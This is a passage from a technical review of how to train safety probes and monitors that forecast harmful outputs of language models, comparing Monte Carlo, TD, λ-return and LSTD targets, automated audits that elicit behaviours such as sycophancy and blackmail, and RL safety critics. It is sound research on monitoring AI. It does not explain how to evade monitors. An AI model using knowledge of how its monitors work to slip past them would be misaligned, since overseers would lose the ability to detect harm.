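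Only the mean estimates V. If a prefix leads to harm 10% of the time and the judge outputs 0 or 1, the maximum of 16 scores is 1 in 81% of cases, while the median and the minimum are almost always 0. A monitor trained on the maximum therefore raises the alarm early and often, while one trained on the minimum raises it late. A developer who wants a more cautious monitor can get a similar effect by training on the mean and lowering the alarm threshold, and the score then still estimates a probability.

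Changing the models that write the continuations had a smaller effect on overall accuracy. F1 on responses was 80.9 with only the small Llama model and 80.4 with only the small Qwen model. A mixture of two models with 32 continuations per prefix scored 81.1, compared with 81.9 for four models and 16 continuations. Doubling the continuations reduces the standard deviation of each label by about 30%, but the score was no higher, so there is no sign that label noise limited the monitor's accuracy.

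The number of labelled prefixes also made little difference. Labelling only every eighth token gave an F1 of 81.9 on responses, the same as the standard version. Labelling every fourth token gave 81.1 despite using twice as many labels, so differences of this size may well be chance. This fits the view that neighbouring prefixes are mostly redundant, and it means that generating fresh continuations takes much less compute than the calculation for every token suggests.

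Kavumba and colleagues could also reuse the labels for other monitors, because each label is attached to a piece of text rather than to a position in a particular tokenizer's output. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained on labels constructed with Llama's tokenizer reached an F1 of 81.3 on responses, compared with 80.2 for the Llama model of the same size.

### Value Probes: Monte Carlo labels on frozen activations

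Jao and Lampinen trained linear probes on the activations of frozen Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The probes guide automated audits, in which an auditor model plays the user and tries to bring out a harmful behaviour in a target model. Because the auditor can try several messages at each point, an audit produces a tree of conversations. Training then works as follows:

1. A judge scores every turn from 0 to 1 for the behaviour in question.
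2. Starting from the ends of the tree, where the target is the turn's own score, the average or maximum backup described earlier gives each turn a target, with a discount of 0.9.
3. The target model's activations at one layer, averaged over the turn, become the probe's input.
4. Linear regression fits the probe to the targets with squared error.

There is a separate probe for each behaviour and model size, and a validation set determines which layer to use.

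Suppose a turn scores 0.1 and has two possible next turns, which end the audit with scores of 0.2 and 0.8. If we average over the next turns, its target is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the turn before it scores 0 and has no other next turn, that turn's target is 0.9 × 0.55 ≈ 0.50. The calculation uses only the judge's scores and the discount factor, 0.9.

Jao and Lampinen use the Bellman equation, but their targets are Monte Carlo labels. They do not bootstrap, which would mean replacing the later target with the probe's own prediction, so a developer could compute all of the targets before the probe exists. The backup only adds up observed scores and, where the conversation branches, averages over the branches as one would average over fresh continuations.

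One weakness of these targets is that they treat the end of a branch as if no harm could follow, so the last turn's target is just that turn's score. If a conversation scores 0.5 on every turn, its target is 3.6 when 12 turns remain, including the current one, and 0.5 on the last turn. The activations may not contain information about when an audit will stop. The target's dependence on the number of remaining turns hardly matters when the probe ranks alternatives at the same turn of the same audit, but it makes the probe's absolute score hard to interpret.

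Jao and Lampinen tested the probes on 18 behaviours, including sycophancy, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare. Their audits used beam search, which keeps only the most promising branches. On each turn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed two messages for each of four conversations, the target model replied to all eight, and the best four continued. Each audit lasted 12 turns, and its result was the highest score the judge gave any turn. For comparison, they also ran Petri, a standard auditing tool in which the auditor decides when to go back and try something else, with the same token budget.

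| How the audit chooses conversations | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, probe (average) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, probe (maximum) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

A higher number means the audit found more of the behaviour. Most of the improvement over Petri comes from beam search, which adds 0.15 to 0.24 even when it chooses conversations at random. Choosing them with the probes adds another 0.06 to 0.10. This gain is small but fairly reliable, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero for both probes and all three model sizes.

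Each probe was a linear model on one layer, yet the probes did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read each conversation and forecast how strongly the target would show the behaviour in the coming turns. Opus needed three calls per candidate, or 288 per audit, while the probes used only activations that the target model had already computed.

It is less clear that the probes succeed because they forecast. Their targets include the judge's score for the current turn, so a probe that only detects the behaviour would also do reasonably well. Jao and Lampinen report a concordance index (equivalent to AUROC for yes-or-no labels) above 0.8 for picking out turns that the judge flags, which is a test of detection. They tried only one discount factor. The most useful comparison would be with a probe trained with a discount of 0, which makes the target the current score alone. If that probe guided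 the search equally well, the later scores would have contributed nothing.

Well-behaved models rarely produce the harmful turns that a probe needs to learn from, so Jao and Lampinen reused conversations from audits of the 4-billion-parameter model. They ran the text through a larger model and trained a new probe on its activations, keeping the judge's original scores. On the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, these probes scored within about 0.01 of probes trained on the model's own conversations. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, they reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice.

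Strictly speaking, a transferred probe estimates the wrong value, because its labels describe how conversations go when the small model writes the replies. The experiment shows that the ranking still carries over well enough to guide a search. An alarm threshold may not carry over, because it depends on the level of the scores and the larger model may misbehave much less often. Monte Carlo training remains stable on data from another model, while bootstrapping may not.

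The way developers collect examples can matter more than the way they fit the probe. In earlier experiments with probes for the same kinds of behaviour, Jao and Lampinen compared four ways of pairing a conversation that shows the behaviour with one that does not. When a separate model wrote the contrasting response, probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 on pairs made the same way but averaged 0.51, about chance, on the other kinds. They had apparently learned to recognise the other model's style. When the target model regenerated the conversation from an earlier turn, probes scored 0.64 on pairs made the same way and averaged 0.61 on the others. Probes trained on a balanced mixture of all four methods did best, averaging 0.72 across the four test sets.

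This is one reason to prefer fresh continuations. Two continuations from the same prefix share a topic, user and author, so the probe has fewer irrelevant differences to exploit.

### What more labels buy

Whether the noise in Monte Carlo labels matters depends on how many judged outcomes a developer can collect. Wu and Wei (2026) measured how probe performance changes with the number of labels in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They built six datasets, covering true and false statements, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and 1 million labels. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect.

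For a model with N billion parameters and D labels, they found that the error is approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

Here E(N) is a floor that remains however many labels there are. It falls with model size as E(N) = A × N^(−α). For true and false statements, the Qwen2.5 family and a probe like the one Cunningham and colleagues use, the constants are A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. With this α, each doubling of model size lowers the floor by about 14%.

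For the 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. Another 900,000 labels would reduce the error by less than 0.01. Larger models need far fewer labels to get near their floor. In separate fits for each model, the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor, while the 72-billion-parameter model needed 240. The formula is only a rough guide. It typically differs from the measured errors by 0.03, and by 0.115 at most.

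Using a larger model is sometimes a more efficient way to reduce the error than collecting more labels. Wu and Wei's formula, fitted to models of up to 7 billion parameters, predicts that reaching an error of 0.13 on the same task takes 14,900 labels with the 7-billion model and 7,230 with the 14-billion model. The number of parameters times the number of labels is then about 5% lower for the larger model, and the measurements confirmed that it was the better choice. A developer who has to monitor a particular model can't switch to a larger one, but can still reduce the error through the choice of probe. On the 32-billion model, a simple probe on the last token did better than the probe that reads every layer and token when there were fewer than about 9,100 labels, and worse when there were more.

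These experiments concern detection, where the text determines the label. A forecaster's labels also depend on chance, which limits its measured performance. Suppose half of all responses begin with B, which has a value of 0.8, and half with C, which has a value of 0.1. A perfect forecaster has an AUROC of 0.85 against the outcomes, because some responses from B are harmless and some from C are harmful. Its error is 0.15, and neither more labels nor a larger model can reduce it. The constants that Wu and Wei found therefore do not apply directly to forecasting.

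The general shape of the curve probably applies if D counts judged outcomes rather than tokens. A developer who can judge 10,000 continuations can label 10,000 complete responses and copy each label across its response, or label 625 prefixes with 16 fresh continuations each. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe stopped improving after about a quarter of their training data, so the number of outcomes may not be the main constraint for a large developer with synthetic data. A developer who relies on human judges, or who studies a behaviour that the model rarely shows, may have only a few hundred outcomes. In that range, the error still falls steeply with each additional label, and a less noisy training target could improve the probe noticeably.

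## Training on the probe's own later predictions: TD, n-step and λ-return targets

Temporal-difference (TD) training replaces the noisy Monte Carlo label with the probe's own prediction at a slightly longer prefix. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. Ordinary supervised learning moves both forecasts towards the outcome once it is known on Saturday. A TD method raises Monday's forecast towards 75% as soon as Tuesday's is made.

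Sutton argues that bootstrapping needs less memory, because learning does not have to wait for the outcome, and that it often gives more accurate predictions. Memory hardly matters for a safety probe, so the case for TD targets depends on accuracy. The language model is frozen, so a developer can compute all activations once and store them. For 1,000 responses of 300 tokens, with 4,000 numbers per token, they take up about 2.4 gigabytes.

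### The algorithm for a linear probe

Suppose a response has T prefixes, the last of which is the complete response. The activations at prefix t are h(t), the probe's prediction is V(t), and the judge's score is y. Training then works as follows:

1. Run the language model over every response once and store h(1) to h(T), together with y.
2. Compute V(t) at every prefix with the probe's current weights.
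3. Set the target z(t) to V(t+1), or to y at the last prefix.
4. Treat the targets as constants and adjust the weights to bring each V(t) closer to z(t).
5. Return to step 2 with the new weights.

At the last prefix, the probe learns to reproduce the judge's verdict on the finished response, as a detector would. Information about harm reaches earlier prefixes only through the probe's predictions at later ones.

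The simplest loss for step 4 is half the squared error, (z(t) − V(t))² / 2, with a plain linear output V(t) = w · h(t) + b. One step of gradient descent with step size α changes the weights to

w + α (z(t) − V(t)) h(t)

and adds α(z(t) − V(t)) to the bias b. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual choice is a sigmoid output with the cross-entropy loss

−z(t) log V(t) − (1 − z(t)) log(1 − V(t))

which works just as well when the target is a fraction such as 0.6. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, use this form to train text classifiers. The weight update looks the same as before, except that V(t) is now the sigmoid's output. Combining a sigmoid with squared error is a poor choice, because it multiplies the update by V(t)(1 − V(t)). If the probe predicts 0.01 and the target is 1, the correction is then about 100 times smaller.

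Suppose the probe predicts 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 at the four prefixes of a response, and the judge then labels the response harmful (y = 1). The TD targets are 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, so the update raises all four predictions. If the judge had labelled the response harmless, only the last target would have changed, from 1 to 0. With Monte Carlo labels, all four targets would have changed from 1 to 0.

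### Why the target has to stay fixed

Step 4 treats the target as a constant even though it comes from the same weights as the prediction. If the gradient also passed through the target, training could reduce the error between 0.3 and 0.6 by lowering the 0.6 as well as by raising the 0.3. Lowering the 0.6 would be a mistake, because the later prediction is based on more of the text.

The damage does not average out over many responses. In the earlier example, prompt A leads to opening B or C with equal probability, and the true values are 0.45, 0.8 and 0.1 for A, B and C respectively. If the probe can learn a separate value for each, and training adjusts both the prediction and its target, the squared loss is lowest at 0.45 for A, 0.625 for B and 0.275 for C. The loss is lower when successive predictions are similar, so training pulls B and C towards A. If training treats the targets as fixed,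 the probe learns the correct values.

One way to hold a target fixed is to recompute it from the current weights before each update and block the gradient through it. Another is to keep a target copy, a frozen earlier version of the probe, and use its predictions for many updates before replacing it with the current version. For a linear probe, the copy is only a few thousand numbers. Updating the copy less often makes the target steadier but slows the spread of information from the end of the response.

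### Looking further ahead

An n-step target uses the prediction n steps later instead of the next one. When a conversation has a score for every turn, this target also includes the scores observed along the way. With a discount factor γ, the two-step target is

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² V(t+2)

so each additional step brings in another of the judge's scores. When the judge scores only the finished response, there are no such scores to add. The n-step target is then just V(t+n), unless the response ends first, in which case it is y.

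In a 500-token response, ten-step targets use the judge's verdict for only the last ten prefixes. For the other 98%, the target is the probe's own prediction from ten steps later, which is based on more text but adds no observed evidence of harm.

The λ-return avoids choosing a single n by averaging over all of them. The n-step target has weight (1 − λ)λ^(n−1), so the weights shrink by a factor of λ with each additional step:

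z(t) = (1 − λ) × [one-step target + λ × two-step target + λ² × three-step target + …]

The n-step target is y whenever n reaches past the end of the response. These targets have a combined weight of λ^(T−t) in the λ-return.

Calculating every n-step target separately would be wasteful, and a short derivation shows how to avoid it. The first term of the average is (1 − λ)V(t+1). In the remaining terms, the two-step target from prefix t is the same number as the one-step target from prefix t+1, because both are V(t+2). Likewise, the three-step target from t is the two-step target from t+1, and so on. The remaining terms therefore add up to λ times the λ-return at the next prefix:

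z(t) = (1 − λ)V(t+1) + λz(t+1)

The calculation starts with z(T) = y and works backwards, with one line of arithmetic per prefix. For the four-prefix response and λ = 0.5, it gives

z(4) = 1

z(3) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85

z(2) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.85 ≈ 0.73

z(1) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.725 ≈ 0.51

The different targets for this response are:

| | Prefix 1 | Prefix 2 | Prefix 3 | Prefix 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
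| Probe's prediction | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| TD target (λ = 0) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Two-step target | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| λ-return (λ = 0.5) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo label (λ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the first prefix, the outcome has a weight of 0.5³ = 0.125 in the λ-return, so a harmless verdict would have lowered that target from 0.51 to 0.39.

Another way to write the λ-return uses the changes between successive predictions. In the example, these are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, followed by a final change of 0.3 from the last prediction to the outcome. The error at the first prefix is

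z(1) − V(1) = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.3 ≈ 0.31

With λ = 1, the changes add up to 0.8, which is the Monte Carlo error. *TPPO* (2026) uses this form to analyse how language models learn from a single reward at the end of a long answer. A change ℓ steps ahead has weight λ^ℓ. When λ is below 1, a change near the end therefore has little direct effect on the beginning.

### Why information travels slowly between tokens

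This weighting becomes a serious problem when every token is a step. In a 500-token response, the first prefix is 499 steps before the last. With λ = 0.95, the standard setting in older reinforcement-learning work, the outcome's weight at that first prefix is 0.95^499, or about 10^(−11), so the judge's verdict has almost no direct influence on the target. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) identifies this decay as one of two reasons why a standard training algorithm fails on long reasoning tasks.

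The weight not placed on the final outcome goes to the probe's later predictions, so the weighting does not by itself shrink the target to zero. If those predictions are good, the target is good too. But at the start of training they contain no information about harm, and that information has to spread back from the end of the response over many rounds. Sutton describes a sequence of three states, all with a prediction of 0.5, that ends in an outcome of 1. TD training with λ = 0 changes only the last state's prediction on the first pass, and the change moves back one more state with each repetition.

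If a probe has a separate value for every position in a 500-token response, and the developer refits it completely each time before recomputing the targets, then with λ = 0 the verdict doesn't affect the first position's value until the 500th refit. With λ = 0.95, the verdict accounts for half of that value after about 26 refits and 95% after about 34.

A real probe uses the same weights at every position. Once it has learned that certain activations at the end of a response are associated with harm, it gives a high score to similar activations anywhere, even before TD updates have carried that information back to earlier positions. How much this helps depends on how similar early and late activations are. Sharing weights can also spread mistakes just as quickly.

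Sutton suggests working backwards through stored sequences, so that each prediction moves towards a later one that training has just corrected. One pass is then enough in principle, but small step sizes remove most of the benefit. With α = 0.1, one pass changes the three predictions from 0.5 to 0.5005, 0.505 and 0.55, so the first barely moves.

### Longer steps or a larger λ

One remedy is to predict only at the end of each sentence, which shortens the chain from 500 links to 20 if the response has 20 sentences. A developer who needs a score at every token can instead use 25-step targets, which shorten the chain by the same factor. The following table gives the outcome's weight at the first prefix of this response under different settings:

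| Setting | Weight of the outcome |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.95 per token | 0.000000000008 |
| λ = 0.99 per token | 0.007 |
| λ = 0.995 per token | 0.08 |
| λ = 0.999 per token | 0.61 |
| λ = 0.95 per sentence | 0.38 |

λ = 0.95 per sentence gives this weight roughly the same value as λ = 0.998 per token. The two settings still produce different targets, because sentence-level training bootstraps only from predictions at sentence ends, which may be more reliable than predictions in the middle of a phrase.

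The same λ also gives the outcome different weights in short and long responses. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes a rule that corrects for this by setting

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

for a response of L tokens, where α is now a constant that the developer chooses. The outcome's weight at the first token is then about e^(−1/α), whatever the length. In the experiments, α = 0.4 worked best, which corresponds to a weight of 0.08. The rule applies there to the training of the language model itself, however, while the value model keeps λ = 1.

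That separation is common in reinforcement learning on language models. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a value model, or critic, alongside the language model and uses it to estimate which tokens helped. Yuan and colleagues use λ = 0.95 to update the language model and λ = 1 to train the critic. *VAPO* (2025) also recommends λ = 1 for the critic, and *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes it as the typical choice when the critic has its own λ. A safety probe corresponds to the critic, which the nearest comparable field usually trains on Monte Carlo returns (λ = 1).

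Yuan and colleagues argue that critics for language models need less noise reduction than critics for games. Rewards in a game accumulate, so the variance of their total can grow as the game goes on. A language model usually receives one score at the end. If that score lies between 0 and 1, the variance of a Monte Carlo label is at most 0.25, however long the response is. Yuan and colleagues also note that training with λ = 1 is ordinary regression, while bootstrapped training tends to be less stable.

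Their full method raised the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 5.6 to 49.0. This gain combines the effect of changing λ with that of training the critic on Monte Carlo returns before reinforcement learning began. They report that both changes were essential.

It is unclear how far this experience applies to safety probes. In PPO, the language model changes during training and each round uses new responses, so information has little time to travel back through any one response. A probe on a frozen model can train on the same activations thousands of times with little compute. Slow learning is therefore a weaker objection to TD targets for probes than for critics, though a developer who stops training too early could still mistake slow learning for a flaw in the targets.

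### Solving for the weights directly

A linear probe with squared error can be trained without repeated passes over the data. Bradtke and Barto (1996), in *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which calculates the weights that TD training would eventually reach.

Let x(t) be the activation vector with a 1 appended, so that w includes the bias. On a fixed set of responses, training stops changing the weights when the updates add up to zero:

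Σ x(t) (z(t) − w · x(t)) = 0

Replacing z(t) with the TD targets turns this into a system of linear equations, G w = c, with

G = Σ x(t) (x(t) − x(t+1))ᵀ

c = Σ x(T) y

The first sum runs over all prefixes of all responses, with x(T+1) set to zero, and the second runs over the responses. Solving the system gives w = G⁻¹c without a step size, starting guess or target copy.

Suppose a developer samples 20 responses from prompt A. Ten continue with B, of which eight are harmful, and ten continue with C, of which one is harmful. If the input merely identifies which of the three prefixes it is, the equations are

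20 V(A) − 10 V(B) − 10 V(C) = 0

10 V(B) = 8

10 V(C) = 1

and the solution is 0.45, 0.8 and 0.1. As Boyan (2002), in *Technical Update*, explains, LSTD in this case builds a model of how often each state follows another and then solves the consistency condition for that model. With real activations, it works with a compressed version of those counts.

The form of G matters because ordinary least squares with x(t) − x(t+1) as the input again gives the wrong values of 0.625 and 0.275 for B and C. Bradtke and Barto trace the problem to noise in the input, which arises because the next state is a random draw. They fix this by multiplying each equation by x(t), which is unrelated to that noise.

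Boyan extended the method to other values of λ by replacing the first x in both sums with a running total, e(t) = x(t) + λe(t−1), which restarts with each response. With λ = 1, the result is exactly linear regression on Monte Carlo labels. *Adaptive Lambda Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning* (2016) writes out the sums for a collection of separate sequences, the form a dataset of responses requires.

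Boyan compared LSTD with ordinary TD training under six step-size schedules, for six values of λ, on a chain of 13 states. LSTD needed fewer sequences to reach a good approximation in every case, and the choice of λ had relatively little effect on its performance. But the chain was an easy case, because a linear function of the inputs could represent the true values exactly.

The main drawback is the size of G. For a probe with 4,000 weights, G has 16 million entries, and building it from 300,000 prefixes takes about 5 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of several layers into one long input. With ten layers of 4,000 activations each, G would have 1.6 billion entries, and solving the equations would take about 1,000 times as long as for one layer.

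LSTD also requires a plain linear output, so some of the probe's predictions may fall below 0 or above 1. Its solution can be very sensitive to noise, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations and the differences x(t) − x(t+1) are therefore small. Boyan inverts the matrix using singular value decomposition, which is numerically robust. Another common precaution is to add a small constant to the diagonal of G.

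For a probe on a single layer, LSTD still seems the best way to compare TD and Monte Carlo targets. A developer can change only λ, with no risk that one version had a worse step size or too few passes. LSTD avoids the slow spread of information from later predictions to earlier ones, but if a linear probe cannot represent the later values well, the targets will still be wrong and the solution will contain the resulting errors.

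### Safety critics in reinforcement learning

For more than two decades, reinforcement-learning researchers have used TD training to estimate danger. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, build on Geibel's 2001 definition of risk as the probability of ever entering an "error state", such as an explosion in a chemical plant. They show that this probability is a value function, namely the expected undiscounted total cost when entering an error state costs 1 and everything else costs 0. This is the same construction as V with a yes-or-no judge.

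Geibel and Wysotzki estimate risk separately from reward because a large penalty for errors would discourage them without measuring how likely they are. Their algorithm moves each risk estimate towards the estimate at the next state, then looks for the policy with the highest reward whose risk stays below a chosen limit. In a small grid world with a limit of 0.13, the policy with the highest reward exceeded the limit on two non-error squares, while the constrained policy stayed within it on every non-error square. They also applied the method to a tank that feeds a distillation column, where the level and concentrations must stay within set bounds.

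Later work calls such an estimator a safety critic. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network as a safety critic for simulated navigation, a four-legged robot and a robotic hand. The target is 1 if the current state is a failure, and otherwise a discount factor times the next-step prediction from a delayed copy of the network. The robot then avoids actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold. The discount makes the critic understate the probability of failures many steps away.

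A binary classifier can learn the long-run probability of failure if its labels come from complete episodes, as the monitors in *Constitutional Classifiers* show for text. Srinivasan and colleagues justify TD training by saying such a classifier could learn only the safety label of a single step. This is a good argument against one-step labels, but not against Monte Carlo training.

Their choice of training data also matters for probes. They train the critic on new episodes in which it already blocks risky actions. Data from early, reckless versions of the robot's policy would make the critic too pessimistic, because even a careful action looks dangerous when reckless ones follow it. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) instead deliberately trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that a robot explores more cautiously. Such a score can be useful as a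 safety margin, but it no longer estimates V.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, apply the idea to behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. A set of logical rules gives the risk u of each individual step. The critic learns the probability that something goes wrong before the behaviour ends, and its TD target, expressed as harm, is

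u + (1 − u)(1 − β)V(next)

where β is the probability that the behaviour ends at the next state. If the current step has a risk of 0.02, the behaviour is certain to continue and the next prediction is 0.1, the target is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118. The target always lies between 0 and 1 if the predictions do.

The system then chooses dangerous behaviours less often. In a simulated city, a critic trained in advance reduced safety violations to almost zero on the larger of two maps. A critic that learned during the task reduced them by 87% compared with the same agent without a shield, and by 83% compared with an agent trained under a safety constraint. These comparisons test the whole shield, and none of the five baselines used the same critic with Monte Carlo labels, so the results do not show that TD training was better for the critic.

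The task also suits TD training better than text generation does. The rules supply a risk estimate at every step, and each behaviour ends at the next intersection, so information has to propagate back only a short way. In a language model's response with a single verdict, it may have to propagate back through hundreds of tokens. A developer could shorten this distance for responses that turn harmful early by having the judge mark the first harmful sentence and treating that point as the end of the response, with an outcome of 1. Harmless responses would still run to the end.

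## When bootstrapping lowers a linear probe's error, and when it adds bias

The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Variance is random scatter around the average, and bias is the gap between that average and the correct value. More responses reduce the variance of both kinds of target, but they do not remove the bias in a TD target when the probe's later predictions are systematically wrong.

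### One prompt, two sources of error

In the running example, where prompt A leads equally often to B (value 0.8) and C (value 0.1), a Monte Carlo label for A has a variance of 0.2475. If the probe already has the correct values for B and C, the TD target has a variance of 0.1225. Averaging over n responses divides both variances by n, so TD needs about half as many responses to reach the same accuracy.

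Now let the probe wrongly give B a value of 0.6. The TD target is then 0.6 or 0.1, which averages 0.35 and is therefore biased by −0.10. The mean squared errors at A are

Monte Carlo: 0.2475/n

TD: 0.01 + 0.0625/n

| Responses from A | Monte Carlo | TD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| 18 | 0.0138 | 0.0135 |
| 19 | 0.0130 | 0.0133 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

TD is better with up to 18 responses, and Monte Carlo is better with 19 or more. The error at B also halved the variance of the TD target by moving the estimate at B closer to the one at C, so low variance doesn't show that a target is accurate.

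TD can remove more variance in longer responses. A Monte Carlo label has the variance of the whole response, V(1 − V), while a one-step target has only the first step's share. If the variance at A were spread evenly over 500 tokens, the one-step target would have a variance of about 0.0005. But if the next prediction had a bias of 0.02, Monte Carlo would still have lower error with more than about 620 responses.

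Kearns and Singh (2000), in *“Bias-Variance” Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, turned this trade-off into a formula. They study a simplified procedure that works in phases. In each phase, the learner samples n new trajectories from every state and replaces each state's estimate with the average of its k-step targets. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the largest error over all states satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

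new error ≤ (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) × √(3 log(k/δ)/n) + γ^k × old error

The first term is noise from the k rewards in the target, and it grows with k. The second is the error in the target that comes from the old estimates, and it shrinks as k grows.

With γ = 0.9, n = 3,000, δ = 0.1 and a starting error of 1, the bound after five phases is 0.79 for one-step targets and 0.68 for ten-step targets. From the tenth phase on, the one-step bound is lower, and it eventually falls to 0.48, while the ten-step bound stays at 0.68. Kearns and Singh conclude that the learner should start with a large k and reduce it as the estimates improve. They found the same pattern in simulations on a ring of five states, where reducing k over time beat every fixed k they tried.

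The formula does not transfer directly to a safety probe. When a judge scores only the finished response, there are no rewards along the way, and the noise comes from which text the model writes. Without a discount, γ^k is 1, so the bound never shrinks. A schedule for λ also matters less on stored data. If a linear probe trains until its weights stop changing, the final value of λ determines those weights, and the earlier values affect only how fast the probe reaches them.

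### Pooling data where trajectories cross

The calculation for A assumed that the correct values of B and C were already known. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) shows where such information can come from and measures how much it helps. It compares the two methods in processes with finitely many states and a separate estimate for each state.

Their main example is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Some visitors click through to a checkout page, which is the same for every version, and a few of those buy. Monte Carlo estimates each version's value from its own visitors' purchases. TD multiplies the version's click rate by the purchase rate at checkout, which it estimates from the visitors to all 100 versions.

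With 1,000 visitors per version, a click rate of 10% and a purchase rate of 5% at checkout, each version produces about five sales. The Monte Carlo estimate has a standard error of 45% of the true value. TD learns the purchase rate from 10,000 checkout visits, so the standard error of its estimate is only about 10%.

The general result of Cheikhi and Russo uses a coupling coefficient. For a state s and a later state s′, this is the fraction of all visits to s′ that come after a visit to s. For one version of the web page and the checkout page, it is 1/100. They average the coefficients over all states that can follow s, including s itself, and give more weight to states that s often leads to and that add a lot of variance. As the dataset grows, this average becomes the ratio of TD's mean squared error to Monte Carlo's:

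error of TD / error of Monte Carlo → C(s)

In the shop example, C(s) is 0.055 rather than 0.01 because each version's click rate still has to be estimated separately. If 100 prompts led to the same B and C as A does, C(A) would be (0.1225 + 0.125/100)/0.2475 = 0.5. About half of the variance comes from the step from A to its opening, and pooling at B and C cannot reduce that part.

A layered chain shows the effect at full strength. Maystre and colleagues adapt it from Cheikhi and Russo to yes-or-no outcomes. There are T layers with W states each. From any state, the process moves to a random state in the next layer, and from the last layer the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct value is therefore 0.5 everywhere. With N trajectories, the comparison for a state in the first layer goes as follows:

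1. About N/W trajectories start there, so the Monte Carlo estimate has a variance of 0.25/(N/W) = 0.25W/N.
2. Each state in the last layer also has about N/W outcomes, so its estimate has the same variance, 0.25W/N.
3. TD carries these last-layer estimates back to the first layer, where it effectively averages all W of them with equal weights.
4. The average of W independent estimates has a variance of (0.25W/N)/W = 0.25/N.

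With W states per layer, TD's squared error is 1/W of Monte Carlo's. For example, with 20 states per layer and 20,000 trajectories, Monte Carlo estimates a state's value from the 1,000 outcomes that followed it, while TD uses all 20,000. The standard error is about 0.016 for Monte Carlo and 0.0035 for TD.

The gain can be even larger for the difference between two states' values, which a system needs to choose between two continuations. In a version of the chain with five states per layer, 120 steps and rewards at every step, Cheikhi and Russo found that TD reduced the error of a single value about fivefold and the error of a difference up to a hundredfold. Once two trajectories reach a common state, TD uses the same estimate for both, so any error in that estimate cancels in the difference.

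Pooling works even when the data cover most states poorly. Mou and Qian (2024), in *Temporal difference learning adapts to incomplete coverage*, prove that TD with a separate estimate for each state does at least as well as Monte Carlo, up to terms that vanish quickly, as long as the data contain enough visits to the state being evaluated. On a random graph with 100,000 states, TD already had lower error than Monte Carlo when most states had never appeared in the data, and at the largest sample size its error was about a sixth of Monte Carlo's. They also prove that TD may not achieve the full reduction in variance until the rare states have enough visits.

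### Text prefixes never merge

None of these gains carries over directly to text. Prefixes form a tree because each one contains everything written so far. Once two responses differ, they can never reach the same prefix again, even if both later contain the sentence "Here are the steps".

On a tree, TD and Monte Carlo give exactly the same answer if every prefix has its own estimate. Take n responses from A, of which n(B) continue with B and n(C) with C, and let k(B) and k(C) be the numbers that turn out harmful. TD's estimate at A is

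n(B)/n × k(B)/n(B) + n(C)/n × k(C)/n(C) = (k(B) + k(C))/n

This is the share of harmful responses, which is the Monte Carlo estimate. The same cancellation happens at every branching point from the ends of the tree back to the prompt, and for every value of λ. In Cheikhi and Russo's terms, all the coupling coefficients are 1 because every response that reaches B has passed through A. Getting the variance of 0.1225 required knowledge of B and C from outside A's own responses.

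Cheikhi and Russo anticipate this problem. If the checkout state also records which version the visitor saw, visitors who saw different versions no longer share a state, so TD can't pool their data and behaves like Monte Carlo. Maystre and colleagues define the state as the whole prefix, so the theory's assumptions hold trivially. They acknowledge that their results for separate estimates no longer strictly apply to language models.

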